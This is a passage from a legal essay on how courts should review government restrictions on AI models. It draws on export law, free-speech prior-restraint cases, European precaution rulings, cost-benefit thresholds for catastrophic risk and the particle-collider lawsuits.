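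The reasoning fits less well here than it did with tariffs. The export statute is meant for controlling exports, and a three-week order against two models looks small beside tariffs that the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. The developer could reply that Roberts considered the size of the power claimed as well as its use so far, and that a power to require a licence whenever a foreigner uses any model would cover a whole industry. That reply is reasonable, but it is uncertain whether five justices would accept it.

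Officials might turn to IEEPA instead, since a ban on foreign use fits its words "prevent or prohibit" much better than a tax did. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to the Berman Amendment, which bars presidents from using the Act against "informational materials". Fable and its outputs arguably qualify, and Legion Legaltech argued this in its June lawsuit.

Courts that interpret the law for themselves will not always favour the developer. An article in Just Security argues that existing export law already covers some AI outputs, because a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system carries the same risk whether an engineer or a model produced it. A judge could agree and still reject a rule requiring a licence for the entire model, because most of its output has nothing to do with missiles.

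Having courts interpret the law for themselves does not make results predictable. In the Pentagon dispute, the D.C. Circuit majority and Judge Henderson each worked out the meaning of "manipulate" from the statute, and they disagreed. The major questions doctrine would probably not have helped Anthropic there, since choosing suppliers is an ordinary part of running a department. The doctrine would matter more if officials carried out Hegseth's threat to compel a company to supply its model.

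### Two attempts to stop publication

Constitutional rights limit even a power that Congress has clearly granted. The most developed examples in American law concern speech, where courts are most suspicious of prior restraints on publication.

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, warning that publication would harm diplomacy and the war effort. Seventeen days after the first article, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Byron White was confident that publication would do "substantial damage to public interests", but he voted for the newspapers because the government had not met the very heavy burden for an injunction, at least without a statute authorising one. Justice Potter Stewart also voted for the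 newspapers. He thought officials were right about some of the documents, but could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, wanted a much narrower review, in which a judge would check only that the subject fell within foreign affairs and that the head of the department had personally found the disclosure harmful. Later events did not support that much trust in officials. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

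*United States v. Progressive* (1979) had the opposite outcome. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print his article. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The government asked Judge Robert Warren for an injunction.

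Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to build a bomb sooner. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He blocked the article and said that the government had met Stewart's test. That test requires that harm will "surely" follow, and Warren had found only that the article "might help". He plainly accepted the lower probability because the possible disaster was so large.

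The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter that disclosed much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeal court ruled on whether Warren was right, so his decision carries little weight as precedent, but it remains the obvious model for a government that wants to suppress a dangerous AI paper. Mark and Scher, who propose classifying some AI research under a scheme like the Atomic Energy Act's, note that courts have rarely ruled on such schemes, partly because prosecuting a leak can expose more secrets.

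Some difference in treatment between the two cases is justified, since Warren had a statute and a technical document to consider, while the justices in 1971 had mostly historical material and no statute. But someone who thinks the danger cannot change the law has to say that Warren should have applied Stewart's test as written, in which case the magazine would probably have won on Warren's own findings.

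### Encryption code

In the 1990s American officials restricted the export of encryption software because they feared that foreign enemies would use it to hide their communications. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the rules required him to get a licence before putting the code online. In 1999 two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

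The Ninth Circuit majority distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which machines run. As the Third Circuit explained in a 2026 opinion, the majority relied on how cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The ruling also depended on the procedure, which gave officials wide discretion, set no deadline once an application went to the president, and did not require officials to defend a refusal in court. The judges did not need to decide how much harm Snuffle might do.

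*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is not binding law, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the rehearing never took place after the government relaxed its encryption rules. Lawyers still cite the case constantly for the idea that "code is speech", but the Third Circuit thinks they exaggerate. In a case about New Jersey's restrictions on computer files for 3D-printing guns, its judges observed that building purely functional code may not be expressive, just as building a car engine is not. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), they held that code can be protected speech but that Defense Distributed, the company with the gun files, had not alleged enough facts to show that its code was.

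Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code that shows some further sign of expressiveness. An answer could affect AI models as much as guns. New Jersey at first declined to respond in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), but it filed a brief opposing review on November 25 after the Court asked for a response.

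### Whether weights and outputs are speech

A company's public statements about AI are speech under any theory. Judge Lin protected such statements in March, in the injunction described in Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). Cases involving the model itself are harder.

Mark and Scher compare weights to object code. Engineers write training algorithms in readable languages and discuss them with each other, so the First Amendment probably protects those algorithms. But nobody writes or reads a trillion weights one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein had made a similar argument in 2024, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that a safety law restricts weights because of what the weights enable people to do, and that courts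 have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He regards weights as data that encode an enormous body of human speech, which people have selected. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Like weights, a digital photograph is an unreadable string of numbers until software displays it.

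The photograph is a good answer to the claim that speech must be readable in its raw form, but it is less convincing as a comparison with a language model. A photograph decodes into one picture that somebody decided to take, while a model can produce endless texts that nobody chose. Some justices have noticed this difference. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression. But Bangert (2025), in *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine*, highlights Justice Barrett's separate opinion, in which she asked whether a human being has made any expressive choice once a platform hands the decision to an AI tool.

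TechFreedom argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that AI outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive information and judge it for themselves, whatever its origin. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused, "at least for now", to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, as reported in The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE responded in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

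FIRE is right to worry about that, because a law that stopped models from criticising the president would be censorship even if no human had composed the criticism. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down such a law. But the argument from readers' rights works best against restrictions aimed at ideas. In *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, TechFreedom's lawyer says that most current proposals would fail strict scrutiny, citing bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. Instructions for making a nerve agent are much easier to restrict. Even Paradis accepts that precedent would support a law against generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

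A restriction aimed at dangerous capabilities would therefore most likely face intermediate scrutiny, which allows no more restriction than necessary. To judge how much is necessary, a court needs some forecast of the danger. The lawsuits over TikTok and over peace training for the Kurdistan Workers' Party show that judges who decide questions of rights independently can still easily take the government's forecast on trust.

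### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech but argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. That seems sensible, since the protections would impose a fairly small burden and courts could strike down a scheme without them years later. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, warns that recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room for federal rules on models whose weights anyone can download.

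The protections come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction all the same, because the censors could take as long as they liked and he would have had to sue to overrule them. Applied to a licence for releasing an AI model, the ruling would require roughly this:

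- The agency decides within a short, fixed time.
- If it wants to refuse, it goes to court and proves that the law allows a refusal. The developer does not have to sue.
- Any ban before the court rules is brief and only preserves the existing situation.
- The court decides promptly.

Later cases relax some of these requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit scheme that ignores the content of speech does not need the full set of procedural safeguards, as long as officials follow adequate standards that a court can enforce. A licence based on what a model can do, such as break into a network, might qualify. Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval scheme would survive as an "administrative prior restraint", a milder kind of restraint than the ban on publishing the Pentagon Papers.

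A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testing a frontier model may take weeks, and a judge then needs time to understand the tests, so "short" would have to mean longer than it did in 1965. The rule about preserving the existing situation suits model weights fairly well. A brief ban before release keeps things as they are, and a developer cannot recall weights once strangers have copied them. An order withdrawing a model already in use changes the situation, so officials should have to justify it sooner. The June letter met hardly any of these conditions. It came without warning or published standards, and Commerce did not have to go to court.

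### Belmarsh and *Kadi*

European judges have also assessed the danger separately from the measure taken against it. After September 11, 2001, Parliament allowed the British government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if it could not deport them. The government held most of these men in Belmarsh prison in London. Such detention breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, so the government had to suspend part of the convention. A state may do this in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but the measure must go no further than the emergency strictly requires.

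In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), eight of nine Law Lords accepted that an emergency existed, some of them with misgivings. Lord Bingham called this a "pre-eminently political judgment" and gave great weight to the government's view. Lord Hoffmann disagreed because he thought terrorism, however deadly, did not threaten the life of the nation. He had earlier written in *Rehman* that judges should leave national security to ministers.

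The Lords nevertheless ruled against the detentions by eight votes to one. The government accepted that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, and it was dealing with them without detaining them indefinitely. Foreign suspects could also go free if they agreed to leave for another country, even one as close as France, which was odd if they were so dangerous. Both facts came from the government's own account, and the Lords could rely on them without estimating the chance of an attack.

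This kind of reasoning would apply well to an AI restriction that covers only foreign users, or only one of several companies with equally capable models. But the Belmarsh detainees had lost their liberty, and judges would probably scrutinise a company's loss of sales less closely. In American courts, foreigners abroad would also find it hard to bring a discrimination claim.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets frozen by the European Union in 2001 after a United Nations committee listed him as a supporter of Al-Qaeda. The EU's institutions argued that its courts could not question a measure that carried out a UN Security Council decision. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that they could, because every EU measure must respect fundamental rights. It annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because he had been given neither reasons nor a chance to reply. It did not decide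 whether he had financed terrorism.

The European Commission then gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on the list. In a second judgment, in 2013, the Court held that at least one reason must have a solid enough factual basis, and that the authorities must supply the evidence if he disputed it, which they had not done. The case had begun as a question purely of rights, but the Court ended up reviewing facts. A right to be heard does little good if the judge believes whatever the official says, so it is hard to separate deference on facts completely from independence on rights.

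### When a legal ruling settles a safety question

The main objection to this view is that a court can change how safe people are without intending to. A judge who decides only that using a model is not an "export" may leave a dangerous model available to everyone. A ruling can also restrict more than safety requires, since the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" covers safe suppliers as well as dangerous ones.

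In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), an early major-questions case, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Food and Drug Administration had no power to regulate cigarettes, even though the majority agreed that smoking was perhaps the greatest single threat to public health in the United States.

Supporters reply that legislatures can amend statutes. Congress did give the agency power over tobacco, but not until 2009. After Belmarsh, Parliament took less than three months to replace detention with "control orders", which could impose curfews and electronic tags on British and foreign suspects alike. In 2020 a federal judge relied on the Berman Amendment to block Trump's emergency order against TikTok. Congress passed a specific statute in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The statute had clearer terms than the order and the support of both parties, but it came almost four years later,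 a delay that would make most orders about a particular AI model pointless.

Roberts's tariff opinion contains a better reply. If judges wrongly give the executive too much power, Congress usually needs enough votes to override a veto before it can take the power back. If they give it too little, the president will gladly sign a bill that corrects the mistake. A mistaken ruling against officials is therefore easier to fix, at least when Congress can agree that the danger is real.

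Courts can also reduce the damage through the remedy. The European Court of Justice left Kadi's assets frozen for up to three months so that the authorities could correct their procedure. The Law Lords could declare the British statute incompatible with human rights but could not strike it down, so the detainees were not released until Parliament had acted. An American judge who found an AI order unlawful could similarly delay her ruling for a few weeks to give officials time to find another legal basis or ask Congress for one.

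None of these replies helps much with constitutional rulings. If the Supreme Court held that model weights are fully protected speech, Congress could not override the ruling by statute, and the justices might take decades to change their minds. Courts therefore have good reason to decide such cases narrowly. As Bangert notes, the justices reminded themselves in the TikTok case to "take care" with new technology so as not to "embarrass the future". A judge who can strike down an AI restriction because the statute does not authorise it should usually do so on that ground, and leave the free speech question for a case that requires an answer.

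## The view that the size of the feared harm should set the standard

A judge who reads the law for herself still has to decide how likely a danger must be before it justifies a restriction. On this view, the worse the harm would be, the less likely it has to be. Officials may act on a small chance of thousands of deaths, but they should have to show that a day of broken websites is probable. Judge Warren reasoned much like this when he stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb.

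### Hand's formula

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than PL. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* notes that this test remains controversial, despite its lasting influence on how American lawyers learn and apply accident law.

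Three years later Hand applied similar reasoning to political speech. The government had prosecuted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate overthrowing the government by force, though nobody had shown that a revolution was close. Hand upheld the convictions, writing that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the limit on speech. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court also upheld the convictions, by six votes to two, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's words in an opinion for four justices.

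The Court later moved away from this test. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so. Advocating an uprising that is unlikely to happen does not meet that standard, however terrible the uprising would be. Strasser (2011), in *Brandenburg and the First Amendment*, calls the rule very protective of speech.

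### The threshold

Suppose a restriction costs society an amount C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. Without the restriction, the expected loss is pL. The restriction is worthwhile if pL is greater than C, so the threshold probability is p* = C/L. If the restriction removes only half the danger, the threshold doubles. For a restriction that costs $1 billion:

| Loss if the harm happens | Threshold if the restriction removes all the danger | Threshold if it removes half |
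|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5% | 10% |
| $50 billion | 2% | 4% |
| $2 trillion | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| $1 quadrillion | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

In the invented case, the ministry forecast a one-in-fifty chance of an attack on the payment system. Withdrawing the model would cost $1 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the attack would cause more than $50 billion in losses. If half the attackers would switch to a rival's model, the losses would have to exceed $100 billion. A judge who is told only that the risk is "catastrophic" can't do this calculation.

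She can also do the calculation in reverse. The ministry would accept a risk of one in a thousand but not one in fifty, which implies that it puts the damage at between $50 billion and $1 trillion. If its own economists estimate $5 billion, its choices are inconsistent, and she can see that without knowing anything about malware.

The main problem with this view is that the threshold probability falls towards zero as the loss grows. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, gives an example from particle physics. Two physicists had written that a new machine posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever" of destroying the Earth. The expected loss depends entirely on what probability that phrase is taken to mean. Johnson puts the loss at nothing if the phrase means zero, but it is infinite if the phrase means one in a trillion.

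Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem has little to do with AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The paper also defends rough estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and doing nothing was one of the choices they had to assess.

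Some estimates of catastrophic AI risk are large, but they cover all of AI over many decades. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. An order against one model removes only the danger that this model adds while the order lasts. Suppose AI as a whole has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and withdrawing one model for a year removes a ten-thousandth of that risk. The order then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so a restriction that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Officials can defend such a figure for a catastrophe that kills much of humanity, but not for a very bad cyberattack.

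### Minimum probabilities

Jonathan Masur, an American law professor, thinks courts should consider the size of a threatened harm only if its probability reaches a certain minimum. *Probability Thresholds* (Masur 2007) argues that the Supreme Court already applies this rule when free speech conflicts with national security. Masur gives two reasons for the rule. Governments have information that their opponents lack, which makes exaggeration hard to catch, and judges, like other people, overestimate unlikely dangers that stir strong emotions.

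In the threshold calculation, where $2 trillion is at stake, overstating the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point adds $2 billion to the expected loss, twice the cost of the restriction in the table. Requiring a minimum probability prevents such small errors from deciding cases in this way. *Brandenburg* sets a high minimum, and the significant-risk rule from the Benzene case sets a lower one.

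Masur's description of the Supreme Court is out of date, because the justices later upheld the ban on training terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, and then the TikTok statute, without requiring any minimum probability of harm. But his two reasons still apply, and they apply strongly to AI, where the images of disaster are vivid and governments keep many of their tests secret.

A minimum probability is hard to apply. A danger of 0.5 percent a year falls below a minimum of 1 percent, but over ten years the chance is about 4.9 percent, so officials could meet the minimum by choosing a longer period. Nor could anyone prove in court that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1.1 percent rather than 0.9 percent. A strict 1 percent minimum would also stop officials from acting on a one-in-200 chance that a million people will die, which seems far too reluctant to restrict products. Courts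 could more sensibly require a minimum level of evidence, such as a demonstrated way for the harm to happen.

### Posner and Sunstein on catastrophe

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and the father of Eric Posner, wanted officials to apply cost-benefit analysis even to the end of the world. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that people find tiny probabilities hard to take seriously, and that lawyers know too little science to correct them. One of his examples was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine on Long Island that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared it might produce a particle that would turn the whole planet into a small, extremely dense ball. Posner used these figures, as Johnson reports them:

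- research benefits of $2.1 billion over ten years;
- building and running costs of $1.7 billion;
- a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over the ten years;
- a loss of $500 trillion if the disaster happened.

The expected loss is $500 million, $100 million more than the net benefit. Posner suggested that the collider might not be worth running.

Posner reached the $500 trillion by valuing each human life at $50,000, doubling the total to account for future generations, and then discounting it. Johnson lowered the value of a life to $35,000 and raised the collider's yearly benefits from $250 million, a figure Posner had admitted he "plucked" from the air, to $350 million. With those changes, the collider has a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have forgotten the doubling, but including it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. At a more usual value of $5 million per life, the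 loss from human extinction would be $30 quadrillion, even without future generations. Counting everyone who might live before the Sun destroys the Earth raises that loss to $3.87 septillion.

If the collider's net benefit is $400 million, these three valuations of the loss (Posner's, the $30 quadrillion and the $3.87 septillion) give thresholds of about one in 1.25 million, one in 75 million and one in ten quadrillion. No court could defend choosing one of them over the others, so cost-benefit analysis gives a judge little help with human extinction. It is more useful for a cyberattack on a payment system, because economists can at least estimate a range for the damage.

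Posner also suggested working backwards, as in the example of the ministry. Dividing the amount a government spends to avert a disaster by the loss it would cause gives the lowest probability that would justify the spending. People can then discuss whether the real probability is likely to be higher. This seems a better use of the formula in court, because a judge can test whether officials are being consistent without making her own forecast.

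Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is more worried about the harm precautions can do. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself because precautions carry risks too. A country that closes its nuclear plants for safety may burn more coal, which also kills people. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was partly a precaution against weapons that turned out not to exist, and it did enormous harm.

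Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option that rules out a catastrophic worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, as long as the precaution doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. He also thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that officials can often give a range, such as between 0 and 5 percent. A range is sometimes enough for a judge to decide. A $1 billion restriction that would avert a $10 billion loss is worth its cost only if the loss is at least 10 percent likely, so it fails at every probability in that range. If the loss is $2 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.05 percent, which is within the range, so the range doesn't settle whether the restriction is justified.

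His point about the risks of precaution helps solve the problem with very large losses. Banks and hospitals may be using the withdrawn model to find weaknesses in their own software. Suppose withdrawing it leaves enough weaknesses in place to raise the chance of the same disaster by q. The threshold is then C/L + q. With a $2 trillion loss and a q of 0.1 percent, it rises from 0.05 to 0.15 percent. As the loss grows, C/L shrinks towards zero but q does not, so even an infinite loss doesn't automatically justify the restriction. Officials have to show that the restriction prevents more danger than it creates, and a judge can check whether they considered this.

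### Precaution in European courts

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have established that it exists. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. Even if they are right, a court would still have to decide whether a particular restriction is justified, as European Union courts have had to do with farm drugs and pesticides.

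Farmers used to feed livestock small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer, to make the animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Its scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

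The court held that authorities can act without proving that a risk is real, but they must first carry out a scientific risk assessment. They cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They also cannot demand zero risk, because no product could meet that standard. The institutions make the political choice of how much risk is acceptable, while independent experts should assess how large the risk is. The institutions may reject their experts' advice, but only with reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The Council met this condition by relying on the committee's own findings and on reports from other scientific bodies.

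Judges then look only for a "manifest error", meaning an obvious mistake in the assessment, or for misuse of power. They do not decide which scientists are right. This resembles American reasoned-decision review, but the duty to answer the experts at their own scientific level is stricter than any duty in the *Seven County* ruling. An official who restricted an AI model against the advice of the government's own testers would have to explain in detail where the testers went wrong.

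*Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021) shows how little certainty the courts require of regulators. In 2013 the European Commission had restricted three insecticides it thought were dangerous to bees. Bayer, which made two of them, argued that the assessment was incomplete. The EU's Court of Justice held that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment when the science is uncertain, and that authorities need not wait for studies that are still under way. This matters for AI because researchers can always run more tests.

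In 2018 the manufacturer BASF persuaded a lower EU court to annul most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting compared with those of not acting. Officials who skip Sunstein's question can therefore lose in EU courts even if the danger is plausible.

None of these rules requires a stronger scientific case for a more expensive restriction. The size of the harm affects which measures are proportionate, but officials must still assess the risk, even when the harm would be terrible. This avoids the worst result of Hand's formula, in which the size of a claimed disaster makes up for a lack of evidence.

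### Contesting a classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent. A developer that disagrees has several options:

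1. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
2. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the rejection. It has two months, plus ten days, to file.
3. If the Commission designated the model itself, the developer can sue within the same period. It can also request a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

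The court would probably review the Commission's technical judgment for manifest error, as in *Pfizer*. Arguing that catastrophe is unlikely might not help the developer much, because the legislature based the class on capabilities and did not set a minimum probability of harm. The developer would do better to show that its model performs well below the leading models even though it used a lot of computing power. Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, a model could also stop qualifying as those models improve.

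The threshold calculation partly supports this light burden of proof. Classification leaves the model on the market, so it is much less burdensome than a withdrawal and a smaller risk can justify it. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For those orders, the ban on acting against hypothetical risks should matter more, as should whether a less severe measure would work. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, which comes close to fresh review.

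### Lawsuits to stop a particle collider

Courts have been much less willing to act on small probabilities when private citizens predict a catastrophe and officials deny it. In 2008, CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons at very high energy. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the U.S. government in Hawaii, alleging that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start one of two other runaway reactions. They wanted American officials to study the danger under the National Environmental Policy Act. Officials answered with a CERN report that found "no basis for any concerns".

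Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) without ruling on the physics. The United States had paid $531 million towards the Large Hadron Collider, less than 10 percent of its cost, and had no vote in running it. Gillmor held that the project was therefore not a "major Federal action" that needed an environmental study. She also rejected a claim based on Europe's precautionary principle, which is not part of American law.

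The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. Standing requires a "credible threat of harm", and he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences". The judges added that a ruling against the American government would not stop CERN, which the government did not control. In June 2026 the same court dismissed young people's challenge to orders promoting fossil fuels, partly because their injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026).

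A German woman living in Zurich asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to make her government act against the collider experiments. The judges refused to hear her complaint in February 2010. They held that she had to give a coherent account of how the collider could cause the disaster, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough. The size of the alleged harm, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from this, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by describing a frightening enough outcome.

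The German judges clearly rejected the extreme form of Hand's formula, and their reasoning applies equally to a government that restricts an AI model. But they did not require a high probability, or even a numerical estimate. Officials would meet the same demand if they showed, step by step, how a model would help someone attack a payment system.

American standing rules also make judicial review one-sided. A developer that loses sales because of a restriction can prove an injury and challenge the restriction in court. Someone who fears that an unrestricted model will cause a catastrophe usually cannot sue. Judges will therefore see many claims that officials restricted too much and very few that they restricted too little. This gives judges a reason to hesitate before inferring from officials' losses in court that officials are generally overcautious.

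Courts have sometimes stopped a dangerous activity even when harm was unlikely. Johnson found a 1946 case in which a mining company was removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above a railway. A lower court refused to stop the work, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision, even though a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds," it wrote. Taken literally, that rule would also forbid railways, since running trains always puts some lives at risk. The case makes more sense as an example of acting on a low probability when everybody understands how the harm would happen.

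### How a judge can test experts without doing the physics

Johnson wanted judges to be able to decide a case like the collider's, but he thought the usual American tests for expert evidence were no help. They include whether anyone can test a theory, but the only decisive test of the critics' theory was to run the collider, which would destroy the Earth if they were right. They also include whether scientists generally accept the theory, but the lawsuit questioned the judgment of the physicists themselves.

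He proposed that judges look instead at how likely the experts are to be wrong. They would ask whether the theory is new and changing, whether the work is likely to contain mistakes, whether the organisation encourages wishful thinking, and whether the experts have a personal interest. CERN did not do well on any of these questions. Physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that CERN's might. CERN then relied on a theory that small black holes evaporate, until a pioneer in the field questioned it in 2004. A third argument for safety, based on the survival of certain stars, followed in 2008. All five members of the group that wrote the safety report worked for CERN's theory division.

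*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) adds another test, comparing what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the collider's black-hole danger "essentially nonexistent". But when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. Johnson also reports that CERN told its officials to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

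Judges could check the claims of both sides in an AI case for consistency. A developer may tell legislators that frontier models could help to build biological weapons and then tell a court that its own model could not. An official may call a model a weapon while other agencies are signing contracts to use it. The judge can ask either side to explain the inconsistency without resolving the science, and there may be a good explanation, such as safeguards on one version of the model.

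A judge can use this method to decide how far to trust an assurance, but not to establish that the danger exists. Nearly every expert on frontier AI works for a developer, a government or a group that campaigns about AI, so a judge who discounts everyone with an interest will have almost nobody left to rely on. Johnson did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. His questions work best as reasons to demand more evidence, such as a test by people outside the organisation.

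### When the chance of a mistake is larger than the risk

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned one of these concerns into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

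P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the chance of catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A judge thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the judge's two figures gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a flawed report. The chance of catastrophe if the report is sound adds just under one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a mistake.

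Serious mistakes are common enough to make this plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a model of medical publishing which implies that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all checked papers as closely as the top journals do. A safety argument for the Long Island collider had about 30 steps, so if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. The argument did contain a flaw, which two researchers found and corrected after the collider had been running for five years.

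The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what that chance is for CERN's collider. If it is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total risk in the example is only about two in a billion. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust a one-in-a-billion assurance, but it doesn't establish that the true risk is one in a million.

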